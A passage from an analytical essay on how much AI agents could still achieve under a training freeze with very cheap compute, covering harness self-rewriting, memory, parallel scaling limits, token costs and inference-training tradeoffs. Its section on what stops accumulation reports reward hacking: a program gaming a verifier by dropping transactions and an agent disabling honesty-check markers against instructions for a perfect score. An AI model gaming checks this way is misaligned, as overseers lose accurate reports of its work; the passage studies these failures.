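GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 thus matched the work of professional engineers, but did not clearly surpass it. Almost all of Sol's gain came from runs that had previously crashed or run out of time. On five further benchmarks its average rose by 12.5 points, mostly because of one of them, where the new harness shortened long search results that had been crashing the old one. On the other four, the average gain was 1.6 points, which could be due to chance. Sol's rewrites therefore mainly made it more reliable. There is some evidence that GLM-5.3's rewrites did more than that, since over half of its gain came from tasks that it had previously finished with a wrong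 answer.

A freeze in December 2026 would begin with mature harnesses such as Codex, which have fewer crashes left to fix. Xu did not test how much a model can improve a mature harness.

### What memory adds

Measurements of agent memory show modest gains that depend on which model takes the notes. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a second model kept notes for a working agent and decided when to remind it of something. A 27-billion-parameter model that had not been trained for this job slightly lowered the agent's average score, from 0.709 to 0.693. After training for the job, the same model raised the agent's success rate on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 37.6% to 41.1%, although the agent's weights stayed fixed. A stronger model, Claude Opus, helped without special training. Notes can therefore improve a system of frozen models if the note-taking model is already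 good at choosing what to record and when to use it, and training can supply that skill if the model lacks it.

The benefit can also stop growing quickly. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) measured how often a model correctly predicted an agent's next action. On ALFWorld's household tasks, accuracy with memory soon rose to about 40% and then levelled off, compared with 16% without memory. On a set of planning problems, accuracy was still rising in the second half of the test, from about 24% to 34%. Predicting an action is easier than completing a task, so these figures show that experience accumulates but don't measure how many more tasks an agent would complete.

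There is less evidence on whether memory makes agents reliable. *Learning on the Job* (2026) notes that earlier studies of learning with frozen weights reported success in single trials and did not measure reliability across repeated trials.

### What stops the accumulation

A large store is useful only if agents can find the right part of it. The thousand agents in the second Fermat run wrote about 2 billion tokens, and a context window of 200,000 tokens could hold a ten-thousandth of that. When a task needs ten notes, even a search that usually finds any given note will often miss at least one. Good organisation reduces the problem, because an agent can use a lemma by reading its statement without the proof, and a program by reading only its instructions.

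Errors can also enter the store and spread. If 2% of notes are wrong and a conclusion depends on 50 of them, the chance that all 50 are right is 36%. GPT-5.6 Luna's falling score shows how one mistake can lead to more. Its first rewrite deleted old messages to save space, sometimes including the user's requests. The agent then took longer because it kept searching for the lost information. Luna wrongly classified these searches as pointless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over three more rounds. No step in the loop checked whether each new version was better than the last.

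A correct fix can still break other tasks. When GPT-5.6 Sol adapted its harness to a sixth benchmark, one new rule made a category of older tasks impossible, and the score on the benchmark containing those tasks fell from 47% to 38%. Xu had mixed in 20 old tasks to catch such damage, but none of those in the last round belonged to that category. Enough compute could largely solve this problem, because the system could rerun every old task after every edit.

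More compute does not help when the score is wrong. One task that Oved and colleagues used was to schedule 100 transactions as quickly as possible. The highest-scoring program scored more than four times as high as any earlier result by scheduling one transaction and dropping the other 99, because the verifier did not check for dropped transactions. Two of 40 runs found this trick, so a single run would probably have missed it. Anything later built on such a program has the same fault.

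Zhang and colleagues wanted an agent to stop inventing the results of tools it had not used, and they detected the inventions with special markers in its logs. After two rounds of changes, one agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers, which disabled the check, despite instructions to leave them alone. The best honest solution scored 1.67 out of 2. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and found that cheating was more frequent when the agents could see it.

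Some skills are hard to write down. A chess master can record openings and rules of thumb, but a beginner who reads them still won't see a position as the master does. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) calls an agent that learns only through notes a "frozen novice", because without the notes it is no more competent than on its first day. The paper accepts that the agent and its notes together may improve substantially. The objection therefore matters most for skills that depend on practised judgement, or on combining more experience than fits in the context.

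Programs partly get around this limit. A model that plays chess badly can write a program that plays well, because the program's strength comes from searching millions of positions. AlphaEvolve's search methods work the same way. This approach only works for tasks that ordinary code can perform, but training another model is one of those tasks, and one of the most effective uses of such code.

### Where the freeze breaks

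The table shows which kinds of improvement each reading of the freeze allows.

| Kind of improvement | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents keep notes and write their own tools | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agents redesign their harness | No | Disputed | Yes |
| A model trains on the problem it is solving | No | No | No |
| Agents train a successor | No | No | No |

Even the strict reading allows some accumulation. If AlphaEvolve is already the harness when the freeze begins, people can let it run and its database can grow. But they cannot use what they learned from one run to improve AlphaEvolve itself.

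AlphaEvolve and systems that train on the test problem both make thousands of attempts at one problem and gradually do better. Someone who saw only the question, the answer and the amount of electricity used could not tell which method had been used. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) distinguishes AlphaEvolve, which stores its progress in programs, from TTT-Discover, which adapts the model's weights to the problem.

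Developers already combine improvements to notes and tools with training. *SIA* (2026) improves an agent's harness until the gains run out, then updates the model's weights. *ENGRAM* (2026) moves an agent's recorded experience into its weights, and describes other systems that build up written skills while training the agent that uses them. A freeze on weight updates would stop each of these methods at the point where notes no longer help and training would be the obvious next step.

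Agents can also train a successor, as the four Claude agents did in their 104 hours of work on a small language model. The Darwin Gödel Machine did not change its underlying model, but Zhang and colleagues propose letting later versions rewrite the code that trains it. Novikov and colleagues suggest training the next Gemini on what AlphaEvolve achieves with the current one. Evolved programs can also speed up training. According to Google DeepMind, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Nobody could legitimately use such speedups during a training freeze, but they would make the freeze easier to break.

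A ban on all training would be hard to apply because much useful software contains a small trained model. AlphaEvolve sometimes has to train a model to score a proposed program, and the system it improved for electricity grids was a neural network. If the rules exempted small models, agents with abundant compute could train thousands of specialized models, for tasks such as predicting power demand or screening molecules, and use them as tools. The system around the large model would keep learning even though the large model's own weights stayed frozen. MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations per training run would allow this as long as the training of each specialized model stayed below it.

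## Steps that cannot be done at the same time

Stored results can only help agents that start later. One of AlphaEvolve's matrix programs came from 15 successive edits, and extra agents could not have made the fifteenth edit before the fourteenth existed. A task's serial depth is the length of its longest chain of steps that must be done in order. It sets the minimum time a team of any size needs to finish the task.

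### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967 for machines with many processors. Suppose that a fraction s of a task has to happen in sequence and that N agents can share the rest equally. Compared with one agent, the team is faster by a factor of

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

As N grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, so the speedup can never exceed 1/s. If s is 5%, the limit is 20. The table gives the results for a project that would take one agent 100 days.

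| Agents | Time needed (days) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 19.6 |
| 1 million | 5.0 | just under 20 |

Going from 1,000 agents to a million saves little more than two hours. Envisioning's entry on parallelism calls the law's limit a theoretical ceiling. Real teams stay below it because they also lose time communicating.

The law applies to a task of fixed size, so it limits how soon a team can finish one project but not how many projects can run at once. A million agents in teams of 1,000 could finish a thousand such projects in just over five days.

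Most tasks don't divide neatly into one serial part and one parallel part. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, represents a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only after the steps it builds on. Let W be the total work in the network and D the work on its longest chain, both in agent-days. N agents then need at least D days and at least W/N days. If no agent is ever idle while a step is ready, and messages take no time, the team needs at most

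D + (W − D)/N

days. This is Amdahl's law again, with s equal to D/W.

Chai simulated teams on random networks that resemble a search for a better training recipe. Each new step is a variant of an earlier one, and later steps generally take longer. Chai scored each team on the share of steps it finished and the highest value it found in any step. A large team can finish a larger share by working on many early steps at once. Extra agents raise the highest value much less if the most valuable results lie at the end of a long chain of steps.

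Reorganising the work can sometimes shorten the chain of steps that must be done in order. In Lean, an agent can use a lemma that another agent has stated but not yet proved, so once a team has settled its statements, it can work on all the proofs at the same time, even if the finished argument has many layers. This probably helps explain the speed of the second Fermat run, which began with 60 such statements. But if a statement turns out to be false, all the work that relies on it is wasted.

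### Why some steps have to wait

An experiment takes time, however many people or agents are waiting for the result. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, by Epoch AI economist Phil Trammell (2026), gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds. Trammell adds that better tools could change this. An accurate simulator of the production line, for instance, could let engineers test many changes at once. *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind similarly expect physical resources and testing to limit AI scientists more than a shortage of promising ideas.

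Researchers also need the result of one experiment to choose the next, and there are too many possible experiments to run them all at once. Trammell points out that even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. Light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross the storage needed to hold them all.

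Testing later decisions before earlier ones are settled speeds up a project, but by much less than the increase in the number of experiments. Suppose a project consists of 1,000 decisions in a row, each between two options, and the right choice depends on the earlier ones. If one experiment takes a day and settles one decision, the project takes 1,000 days. A laboratory that runs about a million experiments at once can test every combination of the next 20 decisions in a day, because 2²⁰ is about a million, so it finishes in 50 days. Running a million times as many experiments makes the project 20 times as fast, and doubling their number again settles only one more decision per day.

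A third delay is that a model has to write each token before it can work out the next. At 50 tokens a second, the speed Zarov and colleagues assumed for their agents, a single instance needs more than two days to write 10 million tokens and about 230 days to write a billion. If the agents in OpenAI's winning Navier–Stokes group wrote 13 million tokens each in 88 hours, they averaged about 41 a second. Cheap compute can speed up one instance somewhat, because a provider can let fewer users share each chip, but any further speedup needs faster hardware.

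Agents may also have to wait for people. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists approvals for research on people and animals, and agreements between universities to share data or materials, all of which can take many months. If a study needs six months of approvals followed by six months of analysis, agents that did the analysis instantly would only halve the total time. Human review of the agents' work would add to the time that remains.

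These delays vary widely between fields. Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* models how much AI can speed up work in areas from cancer treatment to software design. The speedup depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. In many fields, cheap compute would let AI perform more of the tasks and be more productive at them, but it would do much less to ease the bottlenecks where a trial or an approval takes years.

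### Duplicated research

Amdahl's law assumes that agents never duplicate work, but in research they often do. As Trammell explains, a country that doubles everything it uses to make goods can produce at least twice as many. But if two research teams write the same paper, the second copy adds almost nothing.

Economists usually allow for this with a formula such as

growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β),

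where A is the level of technology, R is the amount of research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The exponent λ describes how much researchers get in one another's way. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make it only 41% faster.

Toby Ord estimated λ for AI agents in his short essay *Swarm Scaling*. According to Clark, Ord found that using ten times as many agents improves performance only as much as letting one agent use three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. A team of four needed twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each member therefore used half as many tokens as the single agent, so the team could in theory finish in half the time. That speedup fits a λ of 0.5, because the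 square root of four is two.

The difference between 0.5 and 0.7 becomes very large for big teams. A million agents would be worth 1,000 times one agent's tokens at the lower value and about 16,000 times at the higher one. Forecasts are also sensitive to λ. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* lowered it from 0.7 to 0.1 in a model that predicts when AI will reach full automation. This delayed the predicted date by five years under the model's central assumptions and by two years under more aggressive ones.

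The penalty should apply only when the number of researchers grows, because the same researchers working twice as fast have no more reason to duplicate one another's work than before. Faster instances therefore help more than additional ones, but cheap compute mostly provides additional ones.

The formula sets no ceiling on the speed of progress for any λ above zero. If λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make progress 1,000 times as fast, finishing a year's work in under nine hours. The formula even implies that, with enough researchers, the robot factory could double its productivity in ten minutes.

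### A ceiling on useful research effort

Trammell finds this implausible and adds a second ingredient, called parallelization technology. It consists of whatever lets people or agents divide research, carry out the parts, coordinate them and put the results together. The scarcer of the two ingredients then determines how much research effort is useful. In its simplest form,

useful effort = min(R, P),

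where P is the amount of effort that current methods can use at once. If P corresponds to 10,000 agents, a million agents make progress no faster than 10,000 would.

Trammell's example of such technology is Anthropic's agent teams, and the Prove2Me platform from the first Fermat run seems to be another. Trammell thinks research in the past was usually limited more by having too few researchers than by having too few ways to use them. If so, we can learn little from historical data about where the ceiling is, because research has rarely reached it.

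The model concerns AI that has automated AI research. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Trammell describes three cases:

- If P grows at least as fast as research effort, the ceiling never matters. Progress explodes whenever the standard model predicts that it will.
- If P grows faster than technology as a whole but more slowly than research effort, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
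- If P grows only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

A training freeze would stop this loop, because researchers could no longer use better algorithms to build a better model. The ceiling would still matter, since cheap compute would rapidly increase the number of agents available for every other kind of research. On the strict reading of the freeze, the harness can't change, so agents beyond P add nothing to a project. On the looser readings, agents or engineers could raise P by improving how a team divides and combines its work, though Trammell notes that finding such improvements is a research problem with the same limits.

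Nobody has measured P for AI agents. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents one well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The results would show at what size extra agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way. Repeating the experiment with better harnesses would show how much that size can change. The fixed period matters because progress on any problem slows as the easy improvements run out, and this slowdown is easy to mistake for the effect of having too many agents.

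The six-hour tests of up to 1,024 agents on rebuilding the program pandoc come close to this design. Scores were still rising slowly with 1,024 agents, but that task divides into parts more easily than research does. NanoGPT's history could also provide evidence. If most of its past improvements work independently of one another, many agents could have found them at the same time. If each works only in combination with earlier ones, agents would probably have had to find them in order.

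*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also calls for targeted experiments, because existing data on the returns to AI research are weak. A commenter on that post would rather study what stops AI from doing the real tasks, such as its difficulty in learning from few examples. Both kinds of study would be useful, because an experiment on team size can show where adding agents stops helping on one problem, but not whether agents can do the rest of a researcher's job.

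### More speed or harder problems?

The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that more agents are useful mainly for speed. They finish many problems sooner, but on harder problems the gains from adding agents often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Naam doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems without a breakthrough in how agents divide the work. *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts more loss and repetition as people put more compute and agents into a problem.

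Naam compares curves from experiments with those assumed in studies that predict an intelligence explosion. One chart goes up to 100 agents. Another extends the curves to a billion agents and measures each curve in units of its own gain from one agent to ten. At a billion agents, the assumed curves are orders of magnitude above the experimental ones.

Such an extension depends heavily on the formula. The table shows three simple curves, each scaled so that the gain from one agent to ten is 1.

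| Shape of the curve | Gain by 10 agents | Gain by 100 agents | Gain by 1 billion agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off (1 − 1/N) | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Logarithm of N | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Square root of N | 1 | 4.2 | about 14,600 |

The logarithm and the square root differ by a factor of about two at 100 agents, which a small experiment could easily miss, and by a factor of about 1,600 at a billion. The largest teams in published work have about 10,000 agents, so no experiment can yet show which curve is right for a billion agents.

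Test scores also differ from research output because a score can't exceed 100%, while the growth models describe a rate of discovery that has no maximum. Scores can flatten because the remaining tasks are longer, as happens with single agents. A flattening score is therefore weak evidence that extra agents contribute less work. It is better evidence for Naam's narrower point that adding agents makes fewer and fewer new problems solvable.

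Naam says that there is less experimental data than he would like and that his conclusions may change as more arrives. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, doubts that the argument matters much while the underlying models keep improving so quickly. That objection does not apply in a freeze, where the models no longer improve.

### Many more tokens, few more experiments

Naam also cites data on OpenAI's use of its own agents. Token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. Naam made the same comparison in an earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), which argues that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The data come from OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026).

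If the number of experiments followed a power law in tokens, these figures would give an exponent of about 0.1, so ten times as many tokens would bring only 25% more experiments. But The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's supply of compute also grew over the period, which could account for part of the rise in experiments. The agents may therefore have contributed less than the factor of 1.6 suggests.

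Other considerations are more favorable to the agents. Experiments on AI models need their own chips, which text from an agent cannot replace, but very cheap compute would loosen that limit, at least for experiments that run on computers. The number of experiments also doesn't measure their quality, and an agent that helps a researcher choose a better experiment may add more than an agent that helps run a second one.

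Researchers have also had little time to adapt. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* estimates the recent growth in the value of the agents' work at public prices, and at that pace usage would grow 124-fold in about seven months. Adoption is very uneven. By mid-August, the median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on agents and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, according to Fortune (2026).

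OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with measures like these, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks. It still thinks agents are meaningfully speeding up its research, and says people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. The comparison fits Amdahl's law well, since one part of the work grew enormously while other parts did not. It supports Naam's claim about hard problems less strongly, because it doesn't test whether a larger team can solve something that a smaller one can't.

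### What large teams might still gain

Some teams have solved problems that single agents did not, as teams of five did in the grid game LP85. So when one agent would get stuck, cooperation can do more than speed up the work. But these teams were small, so the result does not show that the benefit keeps growing with team size, and a team of a million might gain little over a team of a thousand.

Coordination may also improve. Clark expects greater returns from large teams as people learn how to make agents work together. He cites the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which agents achieved more together than the sum of their separate efforts. There is also direct evidence from the software company Cursor. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compares the company's old and new agent teams on building the database program SQLite from scratch. The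 new teams produced work of similar quality at a fraction of the cost. That is a large saving at today's token prices, but it would matter less if compute were almost free. Coordination would then need to improve in a way that lets larger teams produce better work.

Copies of a model have an advantage over human researchers here because, as Trammell notes, they can start with identical weights and contexts, and can share code and experiment logs without years of education. Replacing people with agents could therefore raise the number of researchers a project can use, perhaps greatly. Trammell expects this to be a one-time jump, after which a growing team could reach a new limit.

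The same similarity makes it harder for the copies to find different ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Developers may eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones by fine-tuning (training finished models further) and by using models that keep learning as they work, but a freeze would rule out both.

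## What cheap compute and energy would buy

If the price of compute fell a thousandfold, people could give every task a thousand times as many tokens for the same money. The measured returns allow a rough estimate of how far one agent would get with that many tokens.

### A thousandfold larger budget

On its narrow cyber tasks, AISI found that 20 times the tokens lengthened the frontier's 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Suppose that the horizon H follows a power law in the token budget B,

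H = a · B^γ,

where a is a constant. Then 20^γ = 14/2 = 7, and

γ = log 7 / log 20 ≈ 0.65.

Increasing the token budget 1,000 times multiplies the horizon by 1,000^0.65, or about 90. The horizon would therefore rise from 14 hours at 50 million tokens to about 1,250 hours, or 31 working weeks, at 50 billion. AISI also describes a model whose horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours. With that model's exponent of 0.60, the same calculation gives about 250 hours, or six working weeks.

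Small errors in the starting figures produce large errors in the result. If the true horizon at the smaller budget was 1.5 hours instead of 2, the thousandfold budget multiplies the horizon by about 170, and if it was 2.5 hours, by 53.

The larger uncertainty is whether the power law continues. AISI's two budgets differ by a factor of 20, and the calculation extends the trend by a further factor of 1,000. If the gains stopped at 500 million tokens, the horizon would stop growing at about 63 hours, and the rest of the budget would add nothing. Nobody knows where the plateau is, though AISI reports that the latest models score even higher with more than 100 million tokens.

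Cyber tasks are also among the most favourable for long runs. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model's performance as nearly flat if it gained less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all ten models tested on the narrow cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. These models received good feedback from the harness, which signalled when they had succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six models were nearly flat by 5 million tokens.

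Tests that mix many kinds of work show smaller gains. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort settings on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. From the lowest setting to the highest, output tokens rose 11-fold and the score rose from 58 to 66. The step from the second-highest setting to the highest raised the cost per task by 38% and the score by one point.

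### Two exponents that are easy to confuse

AISI's other power law relates the length of a task to the fewest tokens any agent used to complete it. That token count grows as task length raised to a power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a token budget 1,000 times as large would seem to allow tasks 1,000 to 19,000 times as long, rather than 90 times.

A horizon requires one particular model to succeed 80% of the time. To find the fewest tokens a task needed, however, AISI took the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens, whichever model made it. It had 11 models to choose from on its own tasks and 20 on METR's.

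Suppose 100 tasks would each take a person ten hours, and for each task some model has succeeded with 10 million tokens. If a company's model solves only 55 of them with that budget and needs 60 million tokens to solve 80, its horizon reaches ten hours at 60 million. If this gap widens as tasks get longer, the horizon grows much more slowly than the fewest-token law suggests. Project planners should use the horizon, because they can't rely on another model's lucky run.

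*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the tokens that GPT-5.4 used per correct answer on mathematical puzzles with the solving times of the fastest five people. Tokens rose as human time to the power of 0.644. AISI's similar exponent of 0.65 describes the inverse relationship, with the horizon as a function of tokens. The puzzle result implies that ten times the tokens are enough for puzzles that take people 36 times as long.

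But the study included only puzzles that the model solved at least half the time, and it acknowledges that this leaves out the ones that are too hard. Among tasks a model can do, longer ones can cost less per hour of human work than short ones. Much of the extra compute goes into making the model succeed reliably on tasks near the limit of its ability, and the puzzle exponent doesn't include that compute.

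### Tokens in money, electricity and hours

The price of a run depends heavily on which kinds of tokens it uses. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $40 per million output tokens, $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million cache reads (input tokens the provider has already processed and stored). A billion tokens therefore costs between $200 and $40,000. Agents mostly reread their context, so long runs should fall near the lower end.

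The table below assumes that of every 1,000 tokens, 950 are cache reads, 42 are new input and 8 are output. The output share is close to that in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which represents long agent work as 128 input tokens per output token. The table uses a writing speed of 62.2 tokens a second, which Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives for that model, and leaves out time spent waiting for tools.

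The electricity used per token can be estimated from how fast chips produce tokens. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's newest generation of chips, installed in about 48,000 racks at the end of 2025, could together produce 500 million output tokens a second on long agent work if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. That is about 10,400 tokens a second per rack. If a rack and its cooling draw 150 kilowatts, each output token takes about 14 joules by this calculation, including the energy for reading the 128 input tokens processed for each one. A larger model would use more energy, and reusing stored context would save some.

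| Tokens in the run | Price | Electricity (kWh) | Writing time for one instance | Task length at 80% success, if the power law holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | $42 | 1.6 | 1.8 hours | 14 hours |
| 1 billion | $850 | 32 | 36 hours | 98 hours |
| 50 billion | $42,000 | 1,600 | 74 days | 1,250 hours |

The largest run costs about $34 per hour of human work it replaces, compared with $3 for the smallest, because the budget grows 1,000-fold while the task length grows only 90-fold. Many specialists charge more than $34 an hour, though the agent would still fail one time in five.

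Prices also vary between models. At OpenAI's list prices, the same billion tokens would cost about $1,770 with GPT-6 Astra and $350 with GPT-6 Sol. Rereading stored context makes up more than half of the Astra bill, since OpenAI charges $1 per million tokens for it, five times Anthropic's rate for Fable 5.2.

Electricity is a small part of these prices. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the largest run uses about $160 of power, or 0.4% of its price. If a frontier model needed ten times as much energy as Kimi K2.6, the share would still be about 4%. Free electricity would hardly make inference cheaper unless chips also became much cheaper.

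Per-run figures like these don't show total energy use. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* starts from demand and considers how much energy inference would take if AI did some fraction of the world's work. If a million people each started a 50-billion-token run, the runs would use about 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours in total, which could noticeably affect a power grid even though each person would barely notice the bill.

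### Chips and writing speed

If power were nearly free, time would limit a single wealthy user before the supply of chips did. All the chips in Epoch AI's estimate could generate the output of a 50-billion-token run in less than a second if the work could be divided among them. But a single instance generates its tokens in sequence, so it would need 74 days. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price, which could cut this to about 30 days.

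A second thousandfold increase, to 50 trillion tokens, would make the problem much worse. By the power law, the horizon would grow to about 55 years of full-time work, but a single instance would need about 200 years to write its share of the tokens, or 80 in fast mode, so a person would finish first. Long before that point, the tokens would have to be split among many instances, which helps only to the extent that the task can be divided.

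Chips are the limit when everyone wants a larger budget at once. Epoch AI assumes that each user needs at least 35 tokens a second, and at that speed the same stock of chips could run at most about 14 million instances on long agent work. It expects capacity for a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year, so a 1,000-fold increase would take 5.6 years. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold over the past year, and at that rate the same increase would take 4.5 years.

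Demand is growing faster, at about tenfold a year by Epoch AI's rough measures, so competition for chips could keep prices up. TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, said in January that it would spend up to $56 billion in 2026 to expand capacity. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC's customers were still asking for more.

AI prices would fall more slowly during a freeze than they have recently. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on the Intelligence Index has been falling about 73-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold drop takes 19 months. Much of the fall comes from new models that reach the same score with fewer parameters or fewer tokens. A freeze would end those gains, leaving mainly the slower ones from better chips and from software that runs existing models more efficiently.

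### How much training inference can replace

A thousandfold increase in inference compute can also be measured by how much extra training would have had the same effect. In Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated this amount for methods such as repeated sampling, written reasoning and tree search, in which a program explores possible moves in a game. The table gives their estimates by task.

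| Kind of task | Increase in inference | Training it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks, unless they need specific facts or very particular skills | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks that involve reasoning in sequence or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checks and many parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

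Each row gives the rate at which inference can replace training and the limit of that exchange. On most language tasks, inference could replace about ten times the training, and spending the rest of a thousandfold inference budget would add little. On reasoning tasks, it could replace about 100 times the training, roughly the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4, leaving aside better algorithms. Villalobos and Atkinson had seen the exchange in the last row only in programming and formal mathematics. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* notes that the exchange often works only within a few orders of magnitude.

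Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses the same rule of thumb, that 1,000 times the inference matches 100 times the pretraining. He finds that on many reasoning tests, 100 times the inference raises a model's score from about 20% to 80%, while the same gain from reinforcement learning takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. But he thinks more inference gives a model more time to solve a problem rather than more intelligence.

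These estimates probably overstate what would be left to gain after a freeze in December 2026. Villalobos and Atkinson compared their methods with models like GPT-4, which typically answered with little written reasoning. Today's models already reason at length, so they already have part of the gain. But developers have since trained models to make better use of long runs, which may have extended the range over which the exchange works.

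Ruiloba Portilla's more recent estimate, that a model with a tenth of the training needs about 25 times the inference (1.4 orders of magnitude) to perform equally well, does not match the GPQA Diamond figures behind it. To score 70%, the models with less training needed 1.6 million tokens and those with more training needed 111,300, a ratio of 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. At that rate, a frozen model would need about 200 times the inference to match a successor with 100 times its training, rather than the 630 times that the estimate implies.

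Even 14.4 may be too high, because it counts tokens rather than computation. A model trained with less compute is usually smaller, so it uses less computation per token. Villalobos and Atkinson note that the computation for one inference is typically close to the square root of the computation for training. If so, a model trained with a tenth of the compute uses about 3.2 times less computation per token, and needs only about 4.6 times the inference computation overall. This estimate comes from a single score on a single exam, so it can't establish the general trade-off between training and inference compute, but it shows how much the result depends on whether one counts tokens or computation.

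### The reasoning floor

An exchange rate assumes that more of one input can make up for less of the other. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models that had learned to reason at length and models that had not. One comparison was between Llama-3.3-70B and a version that DeepSeek had trained further on reasoning generated by its model R1. Even with 256 attempts per question, the ordinary Llama could not match the reasoning version, which used far less compute.

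Wang and colleagues call the level where the ordinary models stopped improving the "reasoning floor". When they cut the reasoning models' thinking short and made them answer, accuracy fell towards the same level. The further training therefore seems to have helped mainly by teaching the models to use a long chain of reasoning. Simple majority voting also did better than most of the more elaborate ways to use extra compute, such as having a model repeatedly revise its answers.

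The study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 as *Think Deep, Think Fast*. Its claim that no amount of inference would lift the ordinary models above the floor is too strong for the evidence. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the gains from voting level off anyway without an outside verifier. A proof checker or a good test suite would have picked out the ordinary models' rare right answers, and Villalobos and Atkinson expect inference to replace the most training on tasks that can be checked this way.

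The result still matters for the thought experiment because the models lacked a particular kind of training, not just a larger amount of training. If people had frozen AI in 2023 and made compute a thousand times cheaper, they could have run enormous numbers of attempts, but only with models that had never learned to reason at length. A freeze today could leave out an equally useful kind of training that nobody has discovered yet.

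### Unlimited compute

In the extreme case, even a very simple program can solve any problem that has a computable solution and a reliable check. The computer scientist Leonid Levin described such a program in the 1970s. *The SP theory of intelligence* (2015) summarises his method, now called Levin search or universal search, as running all possible programs in alternation until one solves the problem.

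There are infinitely many programs, so the usual version gives shorter ones more time. A program that is L bits long gets a share of about 2^(−L) of the computer's time. If that program would find the solution in t steps on its own, the search finds it within about

2^L · t

steps, plus the time needed for checking. The search needs no intelligence and no training. It only has to recognise a right answer.

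The factor 2^L makes the method useless for almost anything of interest. The world's AI chips are equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If each operation counts as one step, all these chips would need about two years to reach a 100-bit program (about 12 characters of text) that finishes in a single step. Making compute a thousand times cheaper would add only ten bits to that length, or slightly more than one character, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000.

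Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the main advocates of this line of research, called its basic concepts "irresistibly powerful and general and simple" in *The New AI*. *The SP theory of intelligence* objects that these concepts are hard to turn into working systems and require well-defined problems, which much of human intelligence does not deal with.

Language models have a similar generality in principle. An ordinary computer works in small steps, each of which reads and changes a little memory. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, can have weights that carry out such steps, with its own written text as the memory. Theorists have therefore found no fixed ceiling on what transformers can compute if their chains of reasoning can be arbitrarily long. But these results concern what some suitable set of weights could do, and a frozen model is limited to the weights it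 already has. Even if it can follow any program it is given, it might never be able to write the program a task requires.

Someone with unlimited compute could also skip training and test every possible set of weights. But storing every possible model with 10 trillion parameters, as Trammell imagines, would take a cube with sides more than 10^(1 trillion) kilometres long. Storing data a thousand times more densely would shorten the sides only tenfold, removing one of more than a trillion zeros. Training avoids this search by measuring the errors of one set of weights and using them to improve it.

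### Missing facts and missing checks

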